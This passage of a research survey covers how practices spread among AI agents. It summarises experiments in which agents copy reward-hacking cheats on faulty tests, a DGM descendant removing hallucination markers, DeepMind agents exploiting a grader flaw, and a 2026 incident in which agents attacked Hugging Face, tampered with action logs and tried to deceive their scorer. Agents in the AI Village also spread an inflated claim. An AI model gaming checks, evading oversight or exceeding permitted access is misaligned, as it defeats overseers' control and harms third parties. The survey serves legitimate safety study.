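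This may be because isolated attempts at a design already leave agents that copy one another little room to do better. If each attempt is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100, the best of 10 averages 91 and the best of 100 averages 99. Maintaining a collection is different because some agents have to look after existing artefacts while others build new ones. SwarmWorld's agents did specialise in this way, as explorers, builders and maintainers, although nobody had assigned them roles. They also formed lasting local groups, with a few agents connecting one group to another.

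SwarmWorld has the best evidence among the shared-world experiments that interaction improved performance, but it is less clear that the advantage came from agents improving on earlier designs. Many agents dividing up the work could build a broader collection of artefacts even if no design was better than an earlier one. Researchers could test this by replacing agents one at a time, as Sasaki and Biro did with pigeons, and checking whether the artefacts kept improving. The same question applies to the score gains that Eichhorn and colleagues found with a message board, since all the agents worked at the same time.

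Reading other agents' work also leaves an agent with less of its budget for its own attempts. Jha and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in an experiment with skill files, which are written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. Agents that could copy their peers' files did not clearly outperform independent learners on the same budget. A shared file has to save an agent more work than it takes to find, read and check, and a capable model may already have much of the information in it.

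Copying may also discourage invention. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out that imitators can do better than inventors when invention takes substantial resources. Invention then becomes rarer, which leaves less worth copying. They argued that the multi-agent algorithms of the time still failed to build one innovation on another, partly because social learning only reproduced behaviour already in the data. Systems that evolve programs avoid part of this problem by continually generating and testing new versions.

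### Three ways for a population to adapt

In the donor game, populations could improve because unsuccessful agents disappeared, because new agents learned from the survivors, or both. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, built a mathematical model to compare the speed of such processes. They distinguish three kinds of evolution:

- **Darwinian:** Each lineage keeps its inherited behaviour, and the more successful lineages become more common. This would happen if a company ran several models without changing them and users gradually abandoned the worse ones.
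- **Lamarckian:** Individuals also learn, and pass on what they have learned. An agent does this when it finds a faster way to run a test and records it in a memory file for its successor.
- **Agent-directed:** Agents also produce variants of themselves, keep the best and decide how many to try. Lo and Zhao mention the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which agents modify their own code, evaluate the new versions and keep successful changes.

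As an illustration of the model, farmers choose each year between a crop that grows only in wet years and one that grows only in dry years. If 60 per cent of years are wet, a population grows fastest in the long run when 60 per cent of its farmers plant the wet-year crop. If all the farmers planted it, the first dry year would wipe out the population.

Suppose the share of wet years rises permanently from 40 to 60 per cent. One farmer in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already plants in the new proportion, and the rest still plant for the old climate. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses by planting in the wrong proportion, and count the generations until 99 per cent of that loss has disappeared.

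Darwinian evolution takes about 145 generations. The well-adapted lineage grows only about 8 per cent faster per generation than the others, so it needs more than 100 generations to make up half of the population.

Lamarckian evolution takes 22 generations to remove 99 per cent of the loss if the other lineage closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap each generation. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so the gap has to shrink to a tenth of its original size. After 22 generations it is 0.9 to the power of 22, or about 10 per cent, of what it was.

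In this example, a variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and learning then closes 10 per cent of what remains. Agent-directed evolution takes about 6.2 generations with one variant per generation. With ten, it still takes about 3.9, because even the best variant can close only half of the gap.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions. Every variant in the model moves in the right direction, which real changes to a program often do not. In this example, Lamarckian evolution is faster in the long run than Darwinian evolution only if learning closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation. That rate depends partly on how faithfully individuals pass on what they have learned, so the advantage could shrink or disappear if agents leave out as much as those in Liu's chains of notes did. The model also has one fixed best behaviour, like the pigeons' shortest route,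 so it is a poor guide to open-ended invention.

The agent controls only how much it searches. If only speed matters, trying more variants always helps. Lo and Zhao compare this to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked at once, shared intermediate findings and built on promising ones. They found a solution in about 88 hours, then spent 17 hours formalising and checking it in Lean. When each variant uses resources, there is a limit to how many are worth trying, and that limit can be lower for harder problems because each attempt achieves less.

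### Improving towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao also analysed what happens when the evaluator that selects variants has the wrong target. The agent approaches that target as quickly as it would the right one, and trying more variants gets it there sooner without correcting the error.

Suppose the evaluator rewards farmers for planting 30 per cent wet-year crops, when the best share is 60 per cent. The farmers' scores rise as they move from 40 towards 30 per cent, but their growth per generation falls from about 8 per cent below the best possible rate to about 17 per cent below it. Someone who saw only the scores would think the population was adapting well.

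In the model, natural selection eventually corrects the error, because the lineage that plants in the best proportion still has more offspring. Selection works faster when the error is large. With a target of 30 per cent, a well-adapted lineage that starts as one farmer in 10,000 would take roughly 50 generations to reach half the population. With a target of 70 per cent, which is much closer to the best proportion, it would take about 400.

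The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a real example of a mistaken target. Its evaluators used markers in the agents' logs to detect when an agent had made up a tool's results. One descendant achieved a perfect score by removing the markers, without fixing the underlying problem. If changes had been selected by score alone, later generations would have inherited this one. Lo and Zhao therefore recommend testing changes independently before keeping them, and ensuring that people can still reject them.

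## How forbidden practices spread through groups of agents

The descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the markers from its logs was reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. Other agents can copy a cheat like this. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheats spread between agents, as labels did on the German wikis, even when the instructions forbid them. Vaid ran 17 experiments, each with a plan fixed in advance, on 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

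### A test that no honest solution passes

Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests, one of which was wrong. If the task were to add two numbers, for example, the faulty test might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. Code could pass that test only by including a special case that returned 5 for this input. The instructions prohibited such special cases. Agents that could not complete the task as specified were supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why.

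Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used in most of the experiments.

Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Before submitting its work, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. Because correct code always failed the faulty test, the check rejected honest work and accepted cheats.

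The record was empty in the first round, yet 33 per cent of team agents cheated. Vaid found the cause in the instructions for teams, where a single sentence told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

### The effect of seeing a cheat

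In later rounds, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The problems themselves could explain some of this gap, since a problem that leads one agent to cheat may lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore ran further experiments with prepared records, in which adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for Luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

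Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected". When the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

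Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one of the two problems, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

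Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so the 44 and 2 per cent do not measure copying alone. These agents may have cheated partly because they had watched honest colleagues fail. In a separate experiment, none of the agents with an empty record cheated, but 14 per cent did after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test.

### Where cheating did not spread

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This shows that a capable model can see a working cheat and still follow the rule, but the result may not apply to other Claude models, since Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model in the study. Many of the detailed findings are about one model, Luna, because it accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents.

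All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem that Vaid used in the networks, so the evidence that a cheat can spread through a large network comes from a single programming problem.

The habit also carried over poorly from one agent to another through notes. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat still had it in their context window when they went on to a new problem, with an empty record, in the same conversation. Of these agents, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, 39 per cent cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if its record had been empty. Seeing the full record seems to matter much more than reading a summary of it, at least for this habit.

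Warnings from honest agents often reduced cheating. When the cheat had no label, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. *Mind Viruses* similarly reports that ideas agents spread by persuasion failed to take hold among agents that researchers had explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

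The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing and placement. After the same warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82 per cent did when the record already listed it as accepted. A note that an honest agent placed above its own code in the record had almost no effect.

In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results show what agents do after seeing one but are a poor guide to how often a first cheat appears in ordinary use.

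### Permission or method

An accepted cheat may spread because agents take its presence in the record as a sign that the group tolerates it, even though the instructions forbid it. It may also spread because it shows an agent how to pass a test that it could not pass honestly. Several of Vaid's experiments with Luna help to compare these explanations.

| What the agents could see | Agents that cheated |
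|---|---|
| An empty record, with no statement about acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| An empty record and the sentence about acceptance | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label or sentence about acceptance | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A teammate's accepted cheat and the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The sentence contains no code, so agents learning a method from it cannot explain the rise from 6 to 44 per cent. The unlabelled cheat has no official approval, yet almost two thirds of agents cheated after seeing it. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, although the rows come from different experiments and are only roughly comparable.

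An unlabelled cheat shows an agent that a teammate was willing to break the rule as well as how to do it, so it doesn't test the effect of the method alone. Vaid looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, scoring it on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed). The score was 0.49 when the model saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat unlabelled. The margins of error overlap, but both scores are clearly above zero.

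An experiment with single agents suggests that cheating spreads because agents learn a method that works, more than because they see that others accept it. Showing agents a working cheat as an anonymous snippet raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60, and presenting it as a teammate's accepted work did not raise the number further.

Some agents may also have thought the task required a wrong answer because the test accepted it. If an official check accepts 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, an agent might conclude that the customer wants 5. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, cheating fell from 86 to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 95 to 81 per cent for Luna.

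### A different ranking of models

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found almost the opposite ranking of models. They trained two small open models, the sources, until both often cheated on programming tests. Agents running on 14 other models read up to ten of a source's successful submissions to earlier problems before writing code for a new one.

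The cheat from one source looked like ordinary test set-up, while the cheat from the other looked unrelated to the task. The table shows how often some of the models cheated after reading ten submissions.

| Model | Cheat that looked like test set-up | Cheat that looked unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 0% |
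| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0% |

No commercial model appears in both studies, so their results do not directly conflict. Claude Opus 5 copied much less than Opus 4.7, and Vaid found no copying in Opus 5.5, so newer versions may be more resistant. But the tasks also differed, since honest code could pass the tests that Hu and colleagues used but not Vaid's. The two columns of the table also show that copying depends heavily on the type of cheat.

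A model that rarely copies on its first attempt may copy on a later one. When agents failed at first, Hu and colleagues showed them the test results and let them try again. In these cases, GPT-5.5 cheated 14.5 per cent of the time after reading three of the first source's submissions and 24.9 per cent after reading ten.

Hu and colleagues point out that some models may copy little because they cannot make the cheat work. This is unlikely to be why Opus 5.5 copied little, since it recognised and reported the faulty test every time.

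### When a cheat grows along a chain

Hu and colleagues also ran transmission chains. The first agent read submissions from the source, and each later agent read only submissions from the agent before it that had passed the tests. They worked out when a rare cheat should become more common:

*R* = *kθ*/*u*.

Here *k* is the number of submissions each agent reads, *θ* is the chance that it cheats if exactly one of them contains the cheat, and *u* is the chance that it passes if none of them contains the cheat. If a small share *x* of submissions contains the cheat, the chance that an agent reads one is about *kx*, so new cheats appear at a rate of about *kxθ*. Submissions pass at a rate of *u*, so the next share is about *kxθ/u*, which is *R* times the old one. The cheat spreads if *R* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

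Suppose agents read five submissions and have an 8 per cent chance of copying a single cheat. On problems they solve 80 per cent of the time, *R* is 5 × 0.08/0.8 = 0.5, and the share of cheats halves at each step. On problems they solve 20 per cent of the time, *R* is 2, and the share doubles. The agents are equally willing to copy in both cases, but their successors see more honest solutions on the easier problems.

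The chains broadly fitted this. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally reduced the share of cheats. On problems that a model solved no more than half the time, cheating persisted in several chains after its source had gone, and it grew in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents.

In the chains where cheating increased, agents also added more comments justifying the cheat, and these comments became more persuasive. Hu and colleagues then gave other models submissions from the sixth agent in one such chain. In the tests with feedback, Llama 3.3 70B cheated in 38 per cent of cases after reading ten of these submissions, but never after reading ten from the original source. The sixth agent ran on a stronger model, so better code may have contributed along with the more persuasive comments.

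Cheats could also pass between agents with different jobs. Hu and colleagues gave 13 models plain-language plans written by the source that disguised its cheat as test set-up. All 13 sometimes carried out the cheat in code.

### Cheating that nobody planted

Researchers at Google DeepMind saw cheating emerge among agents without having planted it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro to study how the agents collaborated on proofs. One agent found a flaw in the program that graded the proofs and shared it through the agents' library. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately by then, and that they used the flaw to pass the other 34 in 27 minutes.

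Cheating began when the agents reached harder conjectures, which is when it should spread according to the formula. About 24 per cent of the agents resisted by checking proofs, warning others, boycotting the work or filing complaints. They had no way to stop the cheat, and nobody monitored the complaint box, as skybrian points out in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, a post on the discussion site Tildes. Vaid suggests they also failed because a warning does little once the system has accepted a cheat.

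### The message board of July 2026

The largest documented case began on 8 July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, and each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Many, much like Vaid's agents, had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way. Some found a shared place where they could leave messages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents used the main message board and had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some agents also tampered with the records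 of their own actions. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls the incident "a canonical event for frontier AI".

The first message on the board asked for ideas about one agent's impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most messages were soon about ways to cheat, and the agents mainly attacked Hugging Face to try to learn how the benchmark scored them. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting an answer in an unintended way, so they put much of their effort into deceiving it. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up such a check.

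### Roles and a successor

The agents gave themselves names, often based on their tasks. The founder of the board called itself PHASEONE10841. About ten hours after the founder's first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. METR gives its name as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld the rest of the name. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its research.

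The successor then organised other agents. While active, it issued roughly 10 per cent of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Some agents "owned" a project, and others recruited volunteers.

The handover preserved more than the short notes in Vaid's experiment did. The successor got a detailed file and still had access to the rest of the board.

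### HOLD, VETO and STOP

Agents that shared files and equipment needed ways to avoid interfering with one another. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to halt an activity. A shared item could have an owner with the sole right to change it.

METR describes a case in which these rules worked well. A file that a whole team needed disappeared, and the agent that owned it did not respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier emergency, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

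Other cases went badly. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead when none replied. Another found that somebody had changed its project despite its HOLD.

The rules also influenced what agents considered allowed. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a data set, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). A different agent obtained access to a cloud service, saw no HOLD on it and reasoned that it could explore the service. The absence of a HOLD seems to have worked as permission, like the word "accepted" in Vaid's record.

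### How the conventions spread

Personal mailboxes are the clearest example of a convention spreading on the board. An agent announced the first one on the evening of 9 July, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, created one because the main list had become too long. Agents working on the same task began to use it. Later that day, an agent looked at a third agent's mailbox, decided to follow this "new convention" and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

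On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, an agent introduced cryptographic signatures, which let readers check that a message comes from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents adopted signatures that day and sent 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A later group of agents found the board and copied the practice from the first, but METR did not study the later group because it arrived after the period METR was investigating.

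### Risks taken for the group

Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left or no apparent chance of passing. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay to avoid wasting its remaining budget. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had nothing to lose and that the result could help hundreds. The first agent appears to have agreed, although METR could not confirm that it went through with the experiment.

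Interest in the scorer was a more common reason for joining the attack than concern for other agents. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as directly assigned and 21 as wishing to help other agents, with some agents given more than one label. METR's staff did not have time to check the labels in detail.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, but such refusals were rare. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

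### What the investigation could establish

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited them to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all their evidence dates from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or the improvised message boards that agents had used in training since May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted.

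The three investigators could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, most of which were extremely long, so they relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The analysis agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The message counts rest mostly on simple text patterns, so they are more trustworthy than the accounts of what agents wanted.

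In their controlled experiments, Vaid and Hu and colleagues chose what each agent could read and measured whether it copied a cheat. In the message board incident, agents created the channel themselves, divided up the work, made rules and sometimes gave up their own chances for the group. The incident shows that a group of agents can organise a forbidden project without a person planning it.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in, but there was no comparable group without a board, so the evidence cannot show how much of this came from social influence. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it", citing both the impossibility of the task and the behaviour of its peers. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, so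 some may have treated another agent's assignment as an ordinary instruction.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on one internal model, so some may have behaved alike without copying each other. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misalignment could be correlated across copies of a model. To measure the board's influence, researchers would have to give similar agents the same tasks with and without access to it. METR could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

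## How to tell a copied practice from a shared habit of the model

Agents that behave alike have not necessarily copied one another. They may share habits because they have the same weights, reach the same solution because they face the same task, or follow the same instructions from a person. The message board incident of July 2026 left this question partly open.

The explanations can also combine. A person might suggest a word to one agent, and 20 others might then copy it.

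### Two groups and two words

Suppose two groups of ten agents work on separate projects for a week. All twenty run on the same model, and each writes a note for its successor when its session ends. Every agent in group A calls this note a "baton", and every agent in group B calls it a "parcel".

If we had seen only group A, all four explanations would be possible. Group B rules out one of them, because identical weights cannot by themselves produce different words. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Even if each agent were equally likely to pick either word on its own, the probability that everyone in one group would choose "baton" and everyone in the other "parcel" is 2 × 0.5²⁰, or about one in 500,000.

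The task could still explain the difference. If group A's project is about a relay race and group B's is about a delivery company, the same model might use a different word for each. A researcher can check this by having 50 agents work alone on each project. If 46 of the 50 on each project write "handover note" and none writes "baton" or "parcel", the model's habits and the task don't explain the groups' words, even together.

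Next, the researcher reads everything that people wrote to the agents. If "baton" appears in group A's instructions, the agents may have picked it up there rather than from one another. If neither word appears there, copying is the most likely explanation, though an unnoticed difference between the groups, such as a template in their software, could also be the cause.

To deal with hidden differences, a researcher can start 20 new groups and put a note labelled "baton" in ten of them, chosen at random. If the word becomes common only in those ten, reading the note caused it. This shows that agents can copy the word, but not that group A did. To show that, the researcher needs records that one agent used "baton" first and that each of the others opened a file containing the word before using it.

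### What each design can identify

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated controls | How often agents adopt a practice with nobody to copy | What happens once they interact |
| Repeated independent populations | Whether the outcome depends on a group's own history | Why every group reaches the same outcome, if they all do |
| Planted variants | Whether seeing an example changes behaviour | How often such examples arise without a researcher |
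| Swapped members | Whether a practice outlasts the agents that began it | Whether newcomers copied it or found it again |
| Exposure records | What an agent could have seen before it acted | Whether it read the material, and whether the task explains both |
| Neutral models | Whether proportional copying is enough to produce a pattern | Whether other processes fit equally well |
| Probes of internal state | Whether an agent that conforms still represents its earlier premise | Whether that premise affects what it does |

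These designs work best together. If ten populations all settle on the same word, the model may have a habit of using it, or the agents may copy one another in a way that reliably favours it, as in the large groups that Flint and colleagues simulated. Isolated controls can distinguish these explanations, because a habit would also appear in agents that work alone.

Running a population repeatedly is especially informative when only the connections between agents change. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) had groups of ten agents rewrite one another's stories for ten generations, with five runs for each kind of network. The stories converged fastest when every agent received stories from all the others, more slowly when the agents were in two cliques, and slowest in a ring. The agents' weights and instructions stayed the same,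 so the difference came from whose stories each agent read. The researchers call these results preliminary.

A researcher can swap members between groups more easily with agents than with the pigeons in Sasaki and Biro's experiment, because moving an agent to another group only requires giving it that group's files. If agents consistently change their wording after the move, something in those files must be the cause.

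Groups being compared also need the same mix of models. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports naming games with models from seven families, in which the other models adopted the stronger model's convention. One model's habit can therefore become a practice that the others copy, and two groups may differ only because one contains a stronger model.

Researchers use probes to look for what behaviour alone can't show. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents questions such as which city is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Família stands. To answer, an agent has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation names. After the agent answered correctly, three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Depending on the model, between 8 and 90 per cent of agents gave in.

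As each agent began its second answer, the researchers converted its internal activity into a ranking of the words it was closest to producing. They compared how often the unspoken link ("Spain" in this example) and an unrelated name appeared in the top 100 words. Among agents that gave in, the gap was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 22 and 24 points for two other models, and 3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer, the gap ranged from 25 to 43 points across all four models.

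An agent can thus repeat the group's answer while still representing a premise that leads to a different answer. Ni and Zou avoid calling this a belief. The 85-point figure comes from only about 50 agents, because few of that model's agents switched to the group's answer. When the researchers strengthened the unspoken link, agents returned to their original answer in only two of the models, so what a probe detects doesn't always control what an agent writes. The method also needs access to a model's internal activity, which companies seldom give outsiders.

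### Machine behaviour and the study of animals

Observing AI systems as one would observe animals is its own field of research. In *Machine Behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues called for a broad research programme on how machines act, arguing that people need this knowledge to control machines, benefit from them and limit their harms. According to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Rahwan had asked why only computer scientists were studying AI algorithms, and recruited 22 colleagues from fields including anthropology and evolutionary biology.

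These questions come from the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who asked of any animal behaviour what it is for, what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual and how it evolved. For the word "baton", the question about development is the most useful. The word may save an agent time whether or not the agent copied it, so knowing its function would not show where it came from.

Researchers who study animal culture have long compared communities of one species, much as the example above compares groups that run on one model. A difference between communities suggests culture if neither genes nor the local environment can explain it. Whiten and colleagues describe wild bighorn sheep that people moved to parts of the United States where the species had died out. Established herds follow the fresh spring grass up the mountains, but the relocated sheep did not. The skill returned and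 improved over decades and generations, which is strong evidence that the sheep were not born with it. A similar test for agents would give new copies an empty workspace. If a practice reappears at once, it is probably a habit of the model.

Comparing groups can also miss culture. Whiten and colleagues cite Schuppli and van Schaik, who argue that such comparisons overlook socially learned practices that are found in every community or that suit local conditions. Schuppli and van Schaik instead recorded what young orangutans watched adults do at close range, and counted 125 socially learned behaviours in one population and 190 in another. The equivalent for agents is a log of the files each one opened. Without it, a researcher might conclude that a word used by every group is a habit of the model, even if agents had carried it from group to group.

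### Moltbook

The largest field site is Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. People set up the agents with a program called OpenClaw. Within days, agents had founded a religion around crustaceans and written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and screenshots had spread worldwide.

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed 4,189,979 posts and 19,617,496 comments by 184,909 agents, up to 6 October 2026. After the launch, the number of active agents a week fell from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that.

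Many of the patterns on Moltbook resembled those among people. A few posts and communities received most of the attention, and discussions slowed down roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as on Twitter. But upvotes increased less with the number of comments than they do on Reddit, where a discussion with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it had only about six times as many. The researchers found that none of the explanations they tested accounted for this difference, including downvotes, the timing of votes, the author's standing and contentious content.

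These regularities are weak evidence of copying. A feed that ranks posts by score can concentrate attention on a few posts regardless of what the agents prefer, and on the German wikis a simple list of recent edits was enough to have this effect. In addition, the analysis counts posts, votes and comments but does not trace words or practices from one agent to another.

Human influence is a bigger problem. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, most of which never posted. The news site 404 Media found that a security hole let people post as any agent. Even an agent that posts by itself follows its owner's settings. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which owners specify what an agent believes, which topics it discusses and when it posts.

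In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure human influence on agents from the timing of their posts. OpenClaw typically wakes an agent every four hours or more, but a person can prompt it at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Li also traced six viral phenomena to their first posts, and none had started with a clearly autonomous agent.

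Evidence from a 44-hour shutdown supports the method only if the timing scores leave out the gap that the shutdown caused. Owners had to log their agents back in afterwards, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. But the shutdown could itself make an agent look irregular. An agent with nine gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, for example, scores 1.5.

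Irregular timing may not mean that a person directed an agent. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that an agent may also post off schedule because another agent mentioned it, because the site limited its requests or because its owner closed a laptop. In *Form Without Function* (2026), 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents were irregular, but their median gap between actions was below four minutes. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. This study included comments and Li's measure did not, so the two are not directly comparable. Still, Li's 54.8 per cent is probably better read as the share of agents whose timing does not show autonomy than as the share that people directed.

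Owners can also influence agents without prompting them to post. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts on 43 features, such as topics, values and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen users. This was also true of agents with no public description, which the researchers interpret as a sign that agents pick up their owners' traits during everyday use. That is plausible, but an agent without a public description may still have detailed private settings. The researchers also found that 34.6 per cent of agents had revealed personal information about their owners that was not in their public profiles.

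Two Moltbook agents may therefore write alike because their owners are alike. A similar problem arises in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026), which examines agents called Chirpers on another social network. The Chirpers' posts moved away from the backstories that people had given them, which suggests social influence. But agents may also connect with others that already resemble them, so similarity between connected agents does not alone show that one copied the other.

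### The AI Village

The AI Village is much smaller, so an observer can follow individual claims through it. AI Digest, a project that tracks what AI can do, started it with four agents working two hours a day and now runs 27 agents for eight hours a day. The agents have a group chat, email, shared documents and memory files, and get a new goal every one to three weeks. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes following the agents as an outside observer and calls the Village a field site rather than a controlled experiment.

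The best example of copying began when the agents offered charities a web page they had built to help people check which benefits they could claim. Heifer International emailed a polite rejection, which was probably automated. The agents recorded this as evidence that their page was useful, and wrote in memory that future messages should mention it. By the end of the project, they were telling people that Heifer used the page to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut its screening time by 90 per cent.

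The claim began with one email, so the model's habits and the task can't explain why the agents named this charity. The claim almost certainly lasted because agents reread and repeated it. The exaggeration is harder to explain, because agents may have copied one another's inflated versions, or each may have had the same tendency to exaggerate. A researcher could test this by giving the original email to agents working alone and comparing their claims.

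Other behaviour in the Village is ambiguous in the same way. When one agent announced that it was finishing for the day, others tended to do the same, but they all worked to the same daily schedule. Later agents also seldom opened the guides that earlier agents had written, and learned the same lessons again. Lessons relearned in this way are better evidence of a shared task and shared habits than of culture.

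The Village, like each town in Emergence World, has been run only once, so nobody knows which of its practices would appear in a second run. Its organisers could find out by starting several Villages from the same saved files.

### Agents with a culture, or a cultural technology

Even if agents do copy one another, some scholars think it is misleading to say they have a culture. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. Shalizi (2025), a co-author of that paper, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how culture passes from mind to mind. On this account, a person who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters are in the chatbot's training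 data.

Their best argument is that culture is worth passing on because individuals add to it by perceiving a changing world, revising their ideas about it and inventing new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write. They considered AI systems very far from having these abilities but accepted that future ones might. Two of them repeat the main point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, which rejects the idea that large models are on their way to becoming agents with their own motives. They add that people have often mistaken markets and states for agents too.

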